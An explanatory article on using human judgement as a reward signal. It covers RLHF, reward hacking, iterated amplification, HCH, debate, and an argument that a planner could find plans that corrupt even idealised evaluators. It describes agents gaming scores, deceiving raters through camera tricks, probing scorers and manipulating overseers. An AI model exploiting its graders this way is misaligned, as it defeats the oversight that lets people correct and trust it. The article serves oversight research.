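# Amplified human evaluators and the limits of human judgement as a reward signal

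## How human judgement becomes a reward, and how the reward can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Points can serve as the reward in a video game, but a summary, legal memo or research plan has no built-in score, so developers use human judgement instead. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which depends on people being able to tell good work from bad.

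Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human judgement usable once people can no longer judge the work unaided. The judge gets more time, or helpers, or an AI opponent that points out faults. Even if such a judge usually gives good verdicts, it may still fail as a reward, because training against it favours whatever it overrates. In what follows, a *planner* is an AI system that proposes answers or plans and that people select or train for high grades. A *grader* is anything that scores those answers or plans, such as a person, a group, a model or a formula. A *judge* is a grader that is a person or a language model.

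### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them any score. They wanted to teach behaviours, such as a backflip, that are hard to define with a scoring formula. While the agent acted and produced recordings, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. At the same time, a separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks, and the agent trained to increase the reward this model predicted. The agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would cost far too much. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the backflip took about an hour of human time.

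The reward model's totals for two clips predict which one a person will prefer. If clip A has a total reward of a and clip B has a total of b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model's rewards so that these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

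Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model, on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

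That headline result is also a human preference, so a fault that contractors tend to overlook would pass as quality in both the training and the test. Ouyang and colleagues ran other checks too, and on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up content fell from 41% to 21%. They describe the training target only as the stated preferences of a particular group of labellers and researchers.

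Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the standard RLHF objective as the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs drift away from those of a reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited sample of outputs. Its scores are unreliable for outputs far from that sample, and hard optimisation pushes the language model towards such outputs.

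A language model can replace the people who compare responses. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model did the same comparison task as the crowdworkers and produced all the harmlessness labels. People still labelled helpfulness, and the rest of the training was unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites later work in which an off-the-shelf model labelled the pairs directly and the results matched those from human labels on summaries and dialogue. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. This difference matters a good deal once a model is optimised against the labels.

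### When the work outgrows the judge

Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average comparison. By contrast, in the summer of 2026, two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what a large group of AI agents had done during a cybersecurity evaluation. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". These specialists were investigating after the fact, whereas a training run needs thousands of verdicts.

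Labellers can lack expertise as well as time. A labeller who cannot follow a proof can still grade how it reads, and Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among the features that reliably win approval. The reward model learns whatever features predict the labellers' choices, even if the labellers meant to reward correctness.

Research on scalable oversight studies whether, in the economics survey's wording, teams of humans and models can supervise problems on which unaided humans underperform. Experimenters test this by "sandwiching": they choose a model more capable than a layperson but less capable than an expert, let the layperson supervise with the model's help, and compare the outcome with expert performance. The hope is that an assisted judge can reach reliable verdicts without being as capable as the planner. In one hypothetical design, HCH, a person can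 pass subquestions to further copies of the same assisted person. In another, debate, one model attacks an answer that a second model defends.

### Is checking easier than producing?

These hopes depend on the claim that evaluating work is easier than generating it. This is true for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, while checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. When the number is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, a computer can still check a proposed pair almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the pair. The check also works regardless of the motives of whoever supplied the numbers.

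Backflips are a looser case. Christiano and colleagues targeted tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, and a viewer can tell a robot's backflip from a fall.

A ten-year company plan, written by a manager who wants the board to approve it, has no check equivalent to the multiplication. The board can check the sums, but whether the plan works depends on events years away. The manager chose what to include and what to leave out, and had months to prepare for the board's questions. If the plan is bad, the board has to find a flaw that the manager had reason to hide, and finding it may take as much knowledge of the business as writing the plan did. Waiting ten years would show whether the plan worked, but the grade would then come too late to be useful.

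*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models part of this difficulty in economic terms. In the model, N qualities of a piece of work matter, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities according to both their true worth and their weight in the grade, and a number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the grade counts. A quality with true worth w and weight r in the grade has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, while a quality outside the grade has only (1 − λ)w. Effort therefore moves away from the qualities that the evaluation leaves out, and the work ends up worse than the same effort could have made it.

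How much worse the plan gets depends heavily on λ, which someone would have to measure. Suppose the ten-year plan has two equally valuable qualities, sound costing now and resilience later, and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort put into it. The board grades only the costing, at its true worth. An even split of effort would be best. With λ at 0.5, 80% of the effort goes into costing, and the plan loses only about 5% of its value. With λ at 0.9, 99% goes into costing, and the loss is about 23%. The theorem therefore shows that some distortion follows whenever the grade has any influence of its own and misses something that matters, but not that the distortion is always serious.

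### Noise, exploitable error and tampering

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward used in training, while performance on the true objective that the developers care about gets worse. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the in-game score served as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but it scored on average 20% more than human players and never needed to finish the race.

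The grader there was a formula. When the grader is a judge, the most worrying error is the false positive, where the judge accepts a wrong or bad answer. Judges err for different reasons, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

Some mistakes are random, as when a tired contractor clicks on the wrong clip. These mistakes favour no particular behaviour, so an agent cannot learn to cause them, and with enough comparisons their effect on the reward model largely averages out. They can still do some harm when each plan in a long list is graded once and someone picks the top one, because that plan will tend to have been overrated by chance. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse.

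A model can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in human judgement because they recur whenever a certain feature is present. In one experiment from the 2017 project on human preferences, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters were not careless, and more raters with the same view would have given the same wrong verdict with more confidence. Collecting extra labels reduces random noise, but it does not correct this kind of error. The team noticed the trick and so could fix the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

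An agent may also interfere with the grading process by rewriting the tests, altering the logs or changing the recorded score. The grade then no longer depends on the judge's judgement. Wang and colleagues call such cases "environment-level" exploitation and separate them from the exploitation of a judge's blind spots. They also count camera-angle tricks as environment-level, which could put the robot hand in that class. It seems more useful to treat the hand as exploiting a blind spot, because it touched neither the camera nor the screen nor the raters' buttons, and a more observant judge would have caught it. The defence against tampering is security (separate machines, protected records), and better judgement helps only in noticing that something has happened. METR found that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Wang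 and Huang conjecture that agents above some level of capability will move from gaming an evaluation to degrading it, though they offer only a partial formal analysis.

### Training with a grade and wanting one

A music teacher praises a pupil for good phrasing. Years later, the pupil may care about phrasing or about praise. The same lessons could have led to either, and the pupil's playing at the time may have sounded the same in both cases.

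The two outcomes are possible for AI systems because of where the reward enters the training process. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, the agent's network receives observations and returns actions. The predicted reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the network, and the network need not represent a rater or a score. The boat in the lagoon is probably best understood as having a steering habit produced by scoring. It would go on circling if someone stopped counting points after training had ended.

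A grader-optimiser is an agent whose only or main aim is a high grade. It would circle the lagoon or finish the race, whichever scored higher, and if it could reach the scoreboard it would consider editing it. It behaves differently from an agent that has merely been trained when there is a new way to raise the grade that training never rewarded. The grader-optimiser takes it because it raises the grade, while the other agent takes it only if its existing habits and aims happen to lead there.

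An agent that behaves well under evaluation may have been shaped by the grade without pursuing it, or may have the grade as its goal, and its good behaviour doesn't show which. Wang and Huang say explicitly that their model treats the agent only *as if* it maximised a weighted sum, and they propose to estimate λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. That comparison would show how closely behaviour follows the grade, but not whether the agent has the grade as a goal. Training may also turn the first kind of agent into the second. Wang and colleagues read recent experiments as evidence that practice in harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task, a strategy that then carries over to new tasks. How often ordinary training has this effect is an empirical question. It matters because a judge that trains an agent without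 becoming its goal has to be right about the behaviour that comes up in training, while a judge that faces a grader-optimiser has to withstand a deliberate search for its mistakes, including ones it has not yet made.

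## How an amplified human is built and used as a grader

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments on human preferences, has also written a series of essays on how people could keep supervising systems more capable than themselves. In his proposals, he starts with an agent that chooses its actions according to a person's ratings, then looks for ways to improve that person's judgement.

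### Approval in place of a goal

An approval-directed agent chooses each action by predicting how highly a human overseer would rate it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano's rule is to pick the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider that action good "upon reflection". He compares this with an agent that looks for the best way to reach a given goal. If the designers get the goal slightly wrong, that agent has a reason to hide the mistake, because a correction would interfere with the goal as written. If a bored overseer rates carelessly, Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to behave carelessly too, and people will probably notice.

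The rule also limits the agent's ability. An approval-directed chess program with a mediocre overseer plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the winning ones. How the overseer uses the rating scale also matters. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has the highest expected rating, since it is the best action 99 times in 100. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate a fatal crossing far below a needless detour.

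Christiano saw that an approval-directed agent might find actions that the overseer rates highly only because he misunderstands them. He suggested making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, since an overseer who saw the step "look for an action I would misjudge" would reject it. That works only if the overseer can inspect and rate the steps. Christiano acknowledged that people would have very crude control over the result of a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour. RLHF is close to such a search because it scores finished outputs.

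### HCH

A better overseer raises the cap, and *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes an idealised one made out of a single person. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore ask a copy of himself a subquestion, and that copy can ask another copy a smaller one, and so on without limit. Christiano considered this the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

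A reader raised one of them in the comments. HCH is a fixed point, so any set of answers consistent with the definition counts as HCH, and there may be many such sets, some of them weird. If Hugh forwarded every question unchanged and repeated whatever came back, a machine that always answered "yes" would fit the definition, and so would one that always answered "no". The ambiguity goes away if the tree stops at some depth, where the last copies have to answer alone. But even a finite tree can be impossible to staff, because if everyone asks ten subquestions, the sixth level down needs a million people.

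### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification approximates such a tree with one person and one model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write H for the person, X for the current model and Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and several copies of X.

A round begins with a question from a large pool. H writes a subquestion that would help answer it, a copy of X answers the subquestion, and H reads that answer before writing the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H uses the answers to answer the original question. In the next step, called distillation, X trains on the original question and H's final answer, so that it learns to give immediately an answer that took H and the copies of X some time. H works with the improved X in the next round.

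To save the person's time, the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. They then used H′ instead of H to produce most of the training data.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn only what H can answer alone. H can then use those easy answers to build slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn. The team never runs more than one level of delegation at a time, but the deeper levels are implicit because X has already learned to reproduce what earlier teams worked out. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

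Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried this on five toy tasks, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person. In one task, the model was given a fixed reshuffling of 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 repetitions. The algorithm split each question in half, so a question about 20 shuffles became one about where ten shuffles take the item and another about where ten more take it from there. The model learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct examples. As the researchers point out, this shows that the training can be stable, but does not show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

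### A water plan, two levels down

Their paper sketches how a person might compare two designs for a public transport system. The same approach works for a water plan. Suppose a planner has written a 300-page plan for a city's water supply over the next 25 years, and an engineer called Ana has an hour to grade it.

Ana asks whether there will be enough water in a dry year, what the plan will cost over its lifetime, which districts will get worse service, and what could go badly wrong.

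The helper with the first question delegates again. It asks how much water the city will use on a dry summer's day in 25 years, how much the reservoir can supply in a drought, and how much the new boreholes can add. The answers are 100, 80 and 30 million litres a day. The helper adds the two supply figures, compares the total with demand, and tells Ana that supply exceeds demand by 10%. She gets similarly short answers to her other questions and weighs them against each other. This involves a value judgement about how much extra cost a safer supply is worth, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei hope that the model will learn such judgements from the way people combine answers.

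Suppose the figure for the boreholes comes from a pumping test after a wet winter, and in a drought they yield only 15 million litres a day. The city will be five million litres a day short. The helper at the bottom copied the number correctly, the helper above it added correctly, and Ana drew a sensible conclusion from what she received. To catch the error, someone in the tree would have had to think to ask when the test took place.

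### Copying the amplified human or satisfying it

What training does with this weakness depends on how the developers distil the team's work into a model.

With imitation, Ana's team writes water plans and the model learns to write the plans the team would have written. Nobody grades the model's own plans, so it gains nothing by quoting a flattering pumping test. But it does inherit the team's oversights. If the team forgets to ask about the weather in one plan out of twenty, a faithful copy will make the same mistake about as often.

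When trained with reward, the model writes the plans and Ana's team grades them. Some of the plans will happen to rely on wet-year tests. These plans need fewer boreholes, so they look cheaper and just as safe, and they get higher grades. Training then makes such plans more common, so the model comes to make regularly a mistake that the team made occasionally.

Developers might still prefer reward, because imitation cannot take the model beyond what the team can write. A reward lets it find plans that the team could not have devised but can recognise as good. Christiano's post on HCH describes both versions. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the system. In the other, a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises that person's evaluation. His intuition was that the reinforcement learning version could probably match the full ability of the underlying learning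 algorithm and that the prediction version probably could not.

The 2018 experiments used imitation, which looks safer than maximising a learned reward. But Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified human and train X to maximise it. Christiano has also called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation.

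Recursive reward modelling uses reward at every stage. The first agent learns from human feedback alone, as the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) have each trained agent help the user evaluate the next agent's work. In the water example, Ana might first train an agent to summarise pumping tests, whose summaries she can check herself. She might then train a second agent to estimate whole supplies, and check its estimates with the first agent's summaries. She judges complete plans with both agents' help, and her verdicts train the planner through a reward model, as in RLHF.

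The scheme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think it holds again if the user also demands an explanation. An explanation helps Ana only if the ones that look right to her usually are right.

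A planner trained this way can exploit two kinds of error. The reward model may mispredict what Ana would say, or Ana and her helpers may be wrong. Leike and colleagues keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, which helps with the first kind because Ana can mark down a plan that the reward model overrated. It doesn't help with the borehole figure, because Ana would approve of that plan too. She also can't simply keep adding generations of helpers. In the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), nested oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time against systems rated 400 points above the baseline overseer on the Elo scale, which comes from chess.

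FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, compared several of these methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers looked at the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper system used to train or check it.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
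| Recursive reward modelling and debate | Medium | High | High |
| Plain imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification with imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgements. Under recursive reward modelling, the incentive is high because the helper's evaluation is part of what the main system is trained to maximise. Under amplification with imitation, the ability is high because the main system consists of copies of the helper and so has inside information about its weaknesses, but training gives it little incentive to use that information.

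FAR.AI's evidence that helpers will have weaknesses comes partly from the board game Go. Its researchers trained a program to play against KataGo, which is stronger than any human player, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not protect it from one trained specifically to beat it. A planner that trains for a long time against one fixed judge is in a similar position to the program that beat KataGo.

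### How errors travel up the tree

In the 2018 experiments, accuracy dropped slightly with each level of depth, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. The effect can grow quickly. A tree with two levels of delegation and four subquestions at each point has 16 answers at the bottom. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 16 will be right about 85% of the time. With a third level there are 64 answers, and the chance that all are right falls to about 53%.

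Repetition can reduce these errors. If three copies answer each question and the majority decides, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and the chance that all 64 answers are right rises back to 98%. Christiano calls this reliability amplification. It works because the copies err independently.

Three copies that read the same wet-year pumping test will all report 30 million litres. Christiano worried about something worse, a message that makes its reader stop cooperating, which he calls an attack. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he writes that showing a corrupting argument to ten copies of himself would just produce ten corrupted copies. A corrupted copy could also include the argument in its answer and so pass it to the copy above. FAR.AI's researchers make the same point about imitative amplification, where one adversarial answer could "infect" the rest of the question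 tree.

### An overseer who sees only short messages

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining many people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His approach is to limit how much each person sees.

He measures the complexity of a message by how unlikely it is to turn up when a well-meaning person picks messages at random. If the probability is µ, the complexity is −log µ, so a one-in-a-million message has a complexity of about 20 bits. Some message is the simplest that would corrupt an individual. If the group can break every question at least as complex as that message into simpler pieces, and passes only these pieces to its members, nobody in the group sees an attack. Corrupting the group therefore takes a more complex message than corrupting a single person. A group whose members are themselves such groups should be harder still to attack.

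The argument depends on the simple messages being safe, which people can test. If an overseer receives only 20-bit messages, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible messages. Christiano estimates that one person producing a test message every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people two million. At that rate, ten people could cover every 20-bit message in about six months. He also guesses that testers looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. On this basis, he felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random messages contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30.

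William Saunders (2018) calculated in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a set of 10^8 messages corresponds to about ten words of typical English, and a set of 10^30 to about 38. At the same rate, a 5,000-word plan has roughly 10^4,000 possible versions, so nobody could test how a reader would react to even a tiny fraction of them.

An overseer can still work on a long plan by handling references to parts of it. The overseer might receive the question "Is [a] larger than [b]?", where [a] stands for the yield of the boreholes and [b] for the amount the reservoir falls short, and could pass [a] to another copy without looking at it. No copy would read a whole persuasive paragraph from the plan. Saunders calls this a low-bandwidth overseer, in contrast to a high-bandwidth one, who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as possible. He points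 out that because the list of possible messages is finite, one could write down the person's response to each and replace the person with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of this table could grade a water plan should therefore also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

Low-bandwidth oversight loses a lot of understanding. In Christiano's example of translation, nobody would see a whole sentence, and quality would fall. After enough rounds the system may no longer know any French and can only recommend a dictionary. An experienced engineer who reads the entire water plan may feel that the chapter on drought is strangely thin, but a low-bandwidth overseer can't form that impression, because it comes from seeing the chapters together. Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason in small, explicit steps, and the AI would learn those steps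 instead of learning to reason from humans.

Christiano thought more could survive than one might expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows before a judge who cannot see it. A player claims that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing lines and angles. If the players still disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily. But a picture is a favourable case because the dispute ends at a pixel that anyone can check, while a dispute about the city's water use in 25 years has no such end point.

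Short messages also leave some dangers. Christiano himself noted that a group of cooperative people can do harm if one asks what the user values, another asks which action is best by those values, and the group then optimises a description that is slightly wrong. He also wrote that security amplification would not be enough to protect an overseer from the agent it is training, since the overseer must also understand what that agent is doing. He later added that his concrete procedure for splitting up messages could not work on its own.

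The borehole error would also pass through this system. The overseer compares a yield of 30 with a reservoir shortfall of 20 and correctly answers that the first number is larger. The plan still leaves the city without enough water, even though every message is short and harmless.

### Tests with people

All of these schemes need people to divide a hard problem into parts that others can solve without seeing the whole. In the late 2010s the research organisation Ought set out to investigate this with participants who each saw only part of a problem. Saunders asks, for example, whether a group can solve a problem from a maths textbook if nobody in it knows the subject and each person has only 15 minutes with the book. He regarded such experiments as relevant to both kinds of overseer, but not equally. If people fail with 15-minute pieces, they will also fail with ten-word pieces, but if they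 succeed, it becomes worth trying to split the pieces further. Success among people who are all trying to help would still not show that the group could withstand a planner that benefits from its mistakes.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, that criticising a criticism may be easier than criticising the original work. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to 32 graduates, most of whom had worked as full-time data annotators. One person reviewed two answers to a question and then gave their own. Another person saw the two answers and two such reviews before answering. On school mathematics, people working alone were right 66% of the time. Accuracy rose to 83% for those who reviewed answers, 91% for those who reviewed reviews, and 94% for those who reviewed reviews of reviews.

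Part of this improvement comes from extra effort, because each of the later answers drew on the work of several people. In mathematics, a majority vote among seven people working alone, which takes about as much effort as the third level of review, reached 86% and so accounts for about 20 of the 27 points gained. The review structure contributed more on an English reading test, where accuracy rose from 49% to 67% and the equivalent vote reached only 57%.

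The pattern changed when the annotators reviewed language models' work on harder questions. Alone, they got 44% of the mathematics questions right. They reached 69% when shown two answers from the larger of two Qwen models, and 70% when also shown the model's reviews of those answers, slightly better than the model's own 62% to 64%. At the third level their accuracy fell to 66%. It also fell at that level with the smaller model, in both mathematics and English. If the sets again had 64 questions, each drop amounts to between one and three questions, too few to show that a third level does harm, but accuracy was no longer rising. Wen and colleagues also found that the models were notably poor at the higher levels of criticism. These models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the result may not hold for current ones. They also hadn't been trained on the annotators' verdicts, so they weren't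 rewarded for wrong answers that looked right to the annotators.

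## The argument that humans thinking for 5,000 years could still be fooled

Ana had an hour and a few helpers to grade the water plan, and with another day she might have asked when the pumping test took place. In a well-known thought experiment in AI alignment, a group of amplified humans spends 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next 100 years. Their answer becomes the plan's score, and an AI planner carries out the plan with the highest score.

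The argument uses diamonds as the goal because they are easy to define. The evaluators only have to count them, whereas Ana had to weigh the cost of a safer water supply against its benefits. Even so, proponents of the argument expect the winning plan to be one that has little to do with diamonds and damages the evaluators' thinking, so that they stop early and write down an enormous number.

### From many plans to a bad winner

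A plan here is a sequence of actions. With ten choices at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible plans, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Every extra step multiplies the number of plans by ten.

Engineers call a system secure if no input can make it misbehave, and nobody has shown that a human mind is secure in this sense. People get tired, panic, become obsessed and believe persuasive nonsense. Proponents conclude that, among so many plans, at least one would impair every evaluator who studied it, and that a planner looking for the highest score will choose that plan.

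To win, the bad plan also has to outscore the best honest one. If the best workable plan yields a trillion diamonds and the evaluators score it correctly, a plan that yields half a trillion still loses when they overrate it by 10%. But evaluators who have lost their judgement could give a bad plan a score with a thousand digits. A cap on the score would remove this advantage, although bad plans might still tie with good ones at the cap.

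A plan could fool the evaluators without spelling out whatever fools them. The evaluators have to work out the plan's consequences, and even a short plan can have complicated ones. For example, its first steps might be to write and run a program that composes a highly persuasive message. Evaluators who traced what the program did would end up reading the message.

Proponents suspect that indirect plans of this kind outnumber direct ones. If spelling out the message takes 60 of the 100 steps, the other 40 can vary in 10^40 ways. If writing a program that composes the message takes only 20 steps, the other 80 can vary in 10^80 ways. Provided the remaining steps don't spoil the effect, far more plans build the program than contain the message.

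The argument applies to Christiano's approval-directed agent, because the agent chooses whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer rates single actions instead of long plans, which helps if there are only a few possible actions, such as the moves in a maze, because people can test how the overseer reacts to each one. It helps much less if an action can be any three paragraphs of English. By William Saunders's estimate of how many messages fit into a given length, there are about 10^240 possible messages of 300 words.

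### Why a simpler goal may not help

Proponents of the argument think the difficulty would remain even if the goal were easier to specify than human values. They expect the same trouble with planting flowers, petting a dog, moving a single strawberry or playing noughts and crosses. An evaluator may know exactly what a flower is, but that knowledge doesn't help if the plan has left her unable to apply it.

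Replacing the people with a formula changes the weakness without removing it. Suppose a computer simulates the world 100 years ahead and counts the diamond crystals. The simulation can't be persuaded, but a planner could look for plans whose results it predicts wrongly. The planner could also arrange for many diamonds to exist only at the moment of counting, or produce a material that fits the formula's definition but isn't what the designers wanted. A neural network trained to recognise diamonds would have its own weakness, since the inputs that activate it most strongly may not be diamonds.

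Noughts and crosses is the weakest of these examples. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, boards, and a small program can correctly tell whether someone has won on any of them. Grading becomes hard again if the planner has to win a game against a person in a real room by any means it likes, because the evaluators then have to judge a whole course of events. The difficulty seems to come from the range of available means, which a simple goal does little to narrow.

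Critics have pointed out an even simpler exception. A grader could give a score of 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. A planner that maximised this score would do what the designers had specified. Proponents accept the example and have narrowed their claim. They now say that nobody knows how to build a maximiser that does what its designers wanted by choosing a real-world plan they could not have written themselves.

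That covers most of the uses anyone would have for a powerful planner. But the claim is about what people currently know how to do, and it leaves open whether a good enough grader could exist.

Proponents also argue that the problem is more than a small error in the goal. If a collector who loves pink diamonds or one who loves white diamonds became immensely capable, the world would fill up with diamonds, perhaps of the wrong colour. But a planner that wants a high *estimate* of the number of diamonds has an entirely different goal, and it will make diamonds only while that is the best way to raise the estimate.

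### A grader that nobody has to build

The argument applies even though no laboratory could wait 5,000 years for a grade, because designers can define a score by what the evaluators *would* conclude. For example, they might tell a planner to choose the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly after long thought. Einstein died in 1955, so the planner can't bribe him or alter his notes. But if some plan would have confused him into giving it top marks, that plan has the highest score by definition.

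This problem is different from tampering, so better server security would not fix it. In practice, the planner would also have to rely on a model of the evaluators, and a plan could score well because the model mispredicts what they would say.

One critic thought the argument treated two kinds of grader as one. The planner's actions can affect a grader who is a person in the world. If the grader is only a procedure the planner uses to compare plans internally, a plan might still exploit it. But the critic saw no reason why this should be more likely in the open world than in a game, or why it should involve dangerous actions.

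The reply was that the argument concerns only the planner's internal grader, and that the open world does make grading harder because more can happen there. A real situation that plays on an evaluator's fears is probably much easier to devise than a position in the video game Dota 2 that makes the evaluator feel compelled to write down a gigantic number.

This answers the point about the open world better than the point about danger. A plan could win because it includes a strange pattern of marks on a blackboard, and carrying it out might waste time but hurt nobody. The argument implies that the winning plan wins because of something other than diamonds, but not that the plan is harmful. Concluding that it is harmful requires a further reason, such as the possibility that the plan builds the persuasive program. Carrying it out would then release that program into the real world.

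### Whether such a plan exists

A large number of possible plans does not imply that any of them would impair the evaluators. A correct multiplication check, for example, never accepts a wrong product, even though there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers to multiply. With 10^100 possible plans, even a tiny fraction matters a great deal. If a fraction of 10^-50 would impair every evaluator, there are 10^50 such plans. But the fraction could also be zero, and evidence that it isn't has to come from what is known about people.

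Saunders estimates that 10^100 corresponds to about 125 words of typical English, or roughly a paragraph. People read paragraphs of this length all day without harm, but other people wrote them, mostly to inform or amuse. Nobody has searched through all the possible paragraphs for the most damaging one.

There is some evidence that people can be fooled in harmful ways, since they lose their savings to fraudsters and join cults. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group in California killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft behind a comet would collect them. One proponent of the argument attributed most such cases to people who shape ideas to win followers. A sceptical reader answered that many of these beliefs come from people who are sincerely trying to answer hard questions. If so, dangerous ideas may be common enough that people stumble on them without anyone designing them.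 The proponent agreed that this made such ideas seem more common than he had thought, but he did not think it affected his main point.

Words and ideas can sometimes overcome even the wish to stay alive, as they did for the members of Heaven's Gate. But nearly everyone who heard of the group stayed away, and the argument requires a plan that works on every evaluator, including any assigned to watch the others for signs of trouble.

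The defeat of the Go program KataGo suggests that a good record is only weak evidence that no exploitable weakness exists. KataGo was a fixed program, and the 5,000-year evaluators are fixed in the same sense, even though people normally learn from defeat. Each plan's score is what they would conclude about it from the same starting point, so they never carry over a lesson from one attack to the next.

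It therefore seems quite plausible that some plan would fool the evaluators, especially if its consequences can include persuasive messages of any length. But this is a judgement about human minds, and the number of possible plans doesn't prove it.

### Whether a planner could find it

Knowing that one of 10^100 combinations opens a safe doesn't help a burglar find the right one. A machine that had tested 10^18 plans every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now. If it picked plans at random, it would probably find one that impairs the evaluators only if more than about one plan in 10^36 did so.

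Researchers often picture an idealised maximiser that examines every possible plan and takes the best, because this saves them from having to describe how it thinks. If a bad plan has the highest score, this maximiser will choose it. No physical machine works this way, and some critics think the picture misleads people about how capable systems would plan.

A real planner would not search at random either. Good diamond plans are also very rare among all possible sequences of actions, and a planner needs information about mines, presses and markets to find them. If it aims for a high grade, information about the evaluators will be useful too. The program that beat KataGo got better at beating it by training against it, not by playing random moves until one happened to work.

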